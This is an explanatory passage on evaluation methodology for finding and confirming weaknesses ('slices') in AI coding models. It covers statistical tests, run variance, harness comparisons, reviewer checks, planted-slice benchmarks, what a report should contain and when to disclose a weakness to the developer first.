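Since each request appears in every version, the team can compare results pair by pair and count only the pairs that differ. If 24 requests fail for Denver on the night of the clock change but pass for Phoenix, and 3 do the opposite, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 20,000 times. Smaller differences are weaker evidence. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed problems with one prompt and 18 of 20 with another. Four results changed in one direction and one in the other, and a split at least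 that uneven would occur by chance 38% of the time.

These experiments can support a cause without proving it. In the Claude Code case, a user's detailed logs recorded a real change in behavior but led to a partly mistaken explanation. A team that isn't sure why a model fails should report the slice anyway and describe the cause as a guess. If the team has narrowed the slice's definition, it also has to measure the failure rate again on new tasks.

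### Repeat the test in other conditions

Coding agents' results vary a lot between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and only 15.5% in all five.

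Scores vary more between runs on a slice than on the full benchmark, because random ups and downs cancel out less with fewer tasks. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1 to 2 points for the full benchmark. For a slice of 50 similar tasks it would be about three times as large, so two runs could easily differ by 5 points or more.

A few runs may not be enough to compare agents on one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model combinations 52 times. If they had compared two combinations using only three runs of each, they would have ranked the weaker one higher 28% to 44% of the time. The study used a single task with a continuous score, so these percentages won't apply directly to pass rates.

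Rerunning the original harness also gives a baseline for judging other harnesses. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared two harnesses for a Qwen model on 570 cases, with three runs per case. Outcomes differed on 134 cases, of which 75 succeeded only under one harness and 59 only under the other. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that switching harnesses usually changed about as many outcomes as running the same harness again, so these differences don't by themselves show that each harness has its own weak spots.

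The OpenCode harness was an exception, at 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another. A team should therefore test the slice in at least two harnesses and compare any difference with the difference an ordinary rerun produces. *From Evidence to Action* also found that a new harness often changes the type of failure, so the team should check whether the errors stay the same.

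A slice of long tasks, such as "tasks that require reading many files", might disappear with better memory handling. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested a harness that shortens old results when the model is running out of room for its history. This helped a lot when space was tight, but on two benchmarks it made little difference when there was plenty. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that machine configuration can also change scores by several points.

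Testing an older and a newer version of the model shows whether the weakness is already disappearing. The team should record exact version identifiers and dates because, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out, the software behind a hosted model can change at any time without a change to the model's name.

### Ask people who did not do the search

The people who found a slice can't easily judge whether its definition is clear, because they already know which tasks they meant. Several outsiders should decide which requests in a mixed set belong to the slice, using only the written definition and without seeing the model's results. The set should include near misses, such as a request for a reminder in exactly 24 hours. If the outsiders disagree about many of the requests, the definition should be revised.

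They should then read a sample of the failures and passes and decide whether the oracle was right. It also helps if they suggest an explanation before hearing the team's. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, three students looked at each group, and all three described the same weakness for only 25% of the groups from slice-discovery methods. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. If an outsider suggests a different explanation, the team can put it through the previous checks as a new hypothesis.

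Reviewers can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues looked at 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in a slice but human annotators had not. They judged that 24 of the comments belonged there, including some that mentioned scripture or church without using the word "Christian".

### Why success on planted slices may not carry over

A discovery method is easier to evaluate when researchers know the right answer, so they often plant weaknesses for it to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 such tests for Domino and its competitors, using photographs, medical images and brain recordings and three kinds of planted weakness.

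- **Rare slices** contain a kind of example that the model seldom saw in training, such as photos taken at night.
- **Correlation slices** break a link that the model relied on. For example, a model that learned to associate birds with sky may report a bird in an empty sky.
- **Noisy-label slices** contain a kind of example for which many of the training labels were wrong.

They measured success mainly by the share of a discovered group's top ten examples that belonged to the planted slice. A group gets a perfect score if all ten belong, even if it leaves out hundreds of other examples from the slice that the model handled well. The score therefore can't detect the problem that misled Johnson and colleagues' students.

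The planted slices also came from categories that already had labels, so a method might do well on them and still miss a weakness that nobody has named. A trained model may have other real weaknesses besides the planted ones, and a method that finds one of those instead gets no credit.

To avoid that, Eyuboglu and colleagues also used simulated models, whose errors outside the planted slice were random. Real models' errors rarely follow such a simple pattern, and the results differed between simulated and trained models. On photographs, one way of turning images into numbers beat another by 9 points with simulated models, but the two performed equally well with trained ones. Success also depended on the kind of weakness. For correlation slices in photographs, a simple method that sorted examples by the correct answer and the model's answer did better than Domino.

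*GH-ESD* (2025), a method for images, adds a statistical test of each proposed slice. A language model judged that 74% of its slices were related to a known weakness, and that the slices together covered 90% of the known weaknesses. "Related" is a looser standard than "correct", so these figures can't be compared with Johnson and colleagues' results.

Planted slices are still useful for ruling out methods, because a method that misses an obvious planted weakness is unlikely to find a subtle real one. But a code generator told to ignore every clock change will fail much more consistently than one that overlooks some of them. Planting the error in only half of the relevant answers would be a harder and fairer test.

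### What the report should contain

Readers need enough information to repeat the test and decide whether the weakness matters to them. The table shows a report for the time-zone example, with invented figures. In the example, the team measured these on a final set of tasks written after it had narrowed its definition of the weakness.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | The request asks for the same local time on another day, and the clocks change in between |
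| Failure rate | 61 of 100 new tasks (95% interval 51% to 70%), one attempt each |
| Comparison group | 21 of 100 tasks failed (14% to 30%), matched for length and a programmer's difficulty rating |
| Search | 200 slices examined, 8 tested on new tasks, 1 confirmed |
| Oracle | Unit tests checked by two people, with 3 faulty tests repaired |
| Model and harness | Exact versions, settings and dates; similar result in a second harness |
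| Examples that pass | The same request for Phoenix, or for Denver on an ordinary night |
| Likely cause | The model overlooks the clock change (moderate confidence) |

The report should include passing examples because they show readers where the weakness ends. Without them, someone might stop using the model for anything that involves a date. The report should also mention the seven candidates that failed the check, because another team may come across the same patterns and wonder whether they are real. It should describe them as unconfirmed, since the tests may have missed smaller gaps.

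The supporting data should include every planned comparison. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* does this well, listing for each comparison the counts, the interval, the probability before and after correction, and whether the researchers had planned the test.

### When to tell the developer first

For an ordinary weakness, such as reminders that go off an hour late, a team can send its report to the developer a week or two before publication. The developer may spot a wrong setting or already know the cause. But users benefit from knowing about the problem, so the team shouldn't wait indefinitely for a reply.

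A longer delay makes sense if publication would help someone cause harm, for example by revealing a phrase that makes a model write insecure login code or a request that leads an agent to delete files. In that case, the team should contact the developer privately, provide a way to reproduce the failure and agree on a publication date. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days. If the weakness is already causing harm, an early warning that leaves out the exact trigger may protect users better than silence.

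Fixing the model won't repair code it has already written. If the slice involves a security hole, the report should explain how to search existing projects for it. Developers of downloadable models can't update the copies people already have, so they need to tell those users about the problem directly.

The team should keep some of its tasks private after it publishes the rest. Developers may train on the published tasks, and a new version of the model could then pass them without handling similar requests any better. Running the private tasks on the new version will show whether the weakness is gone.
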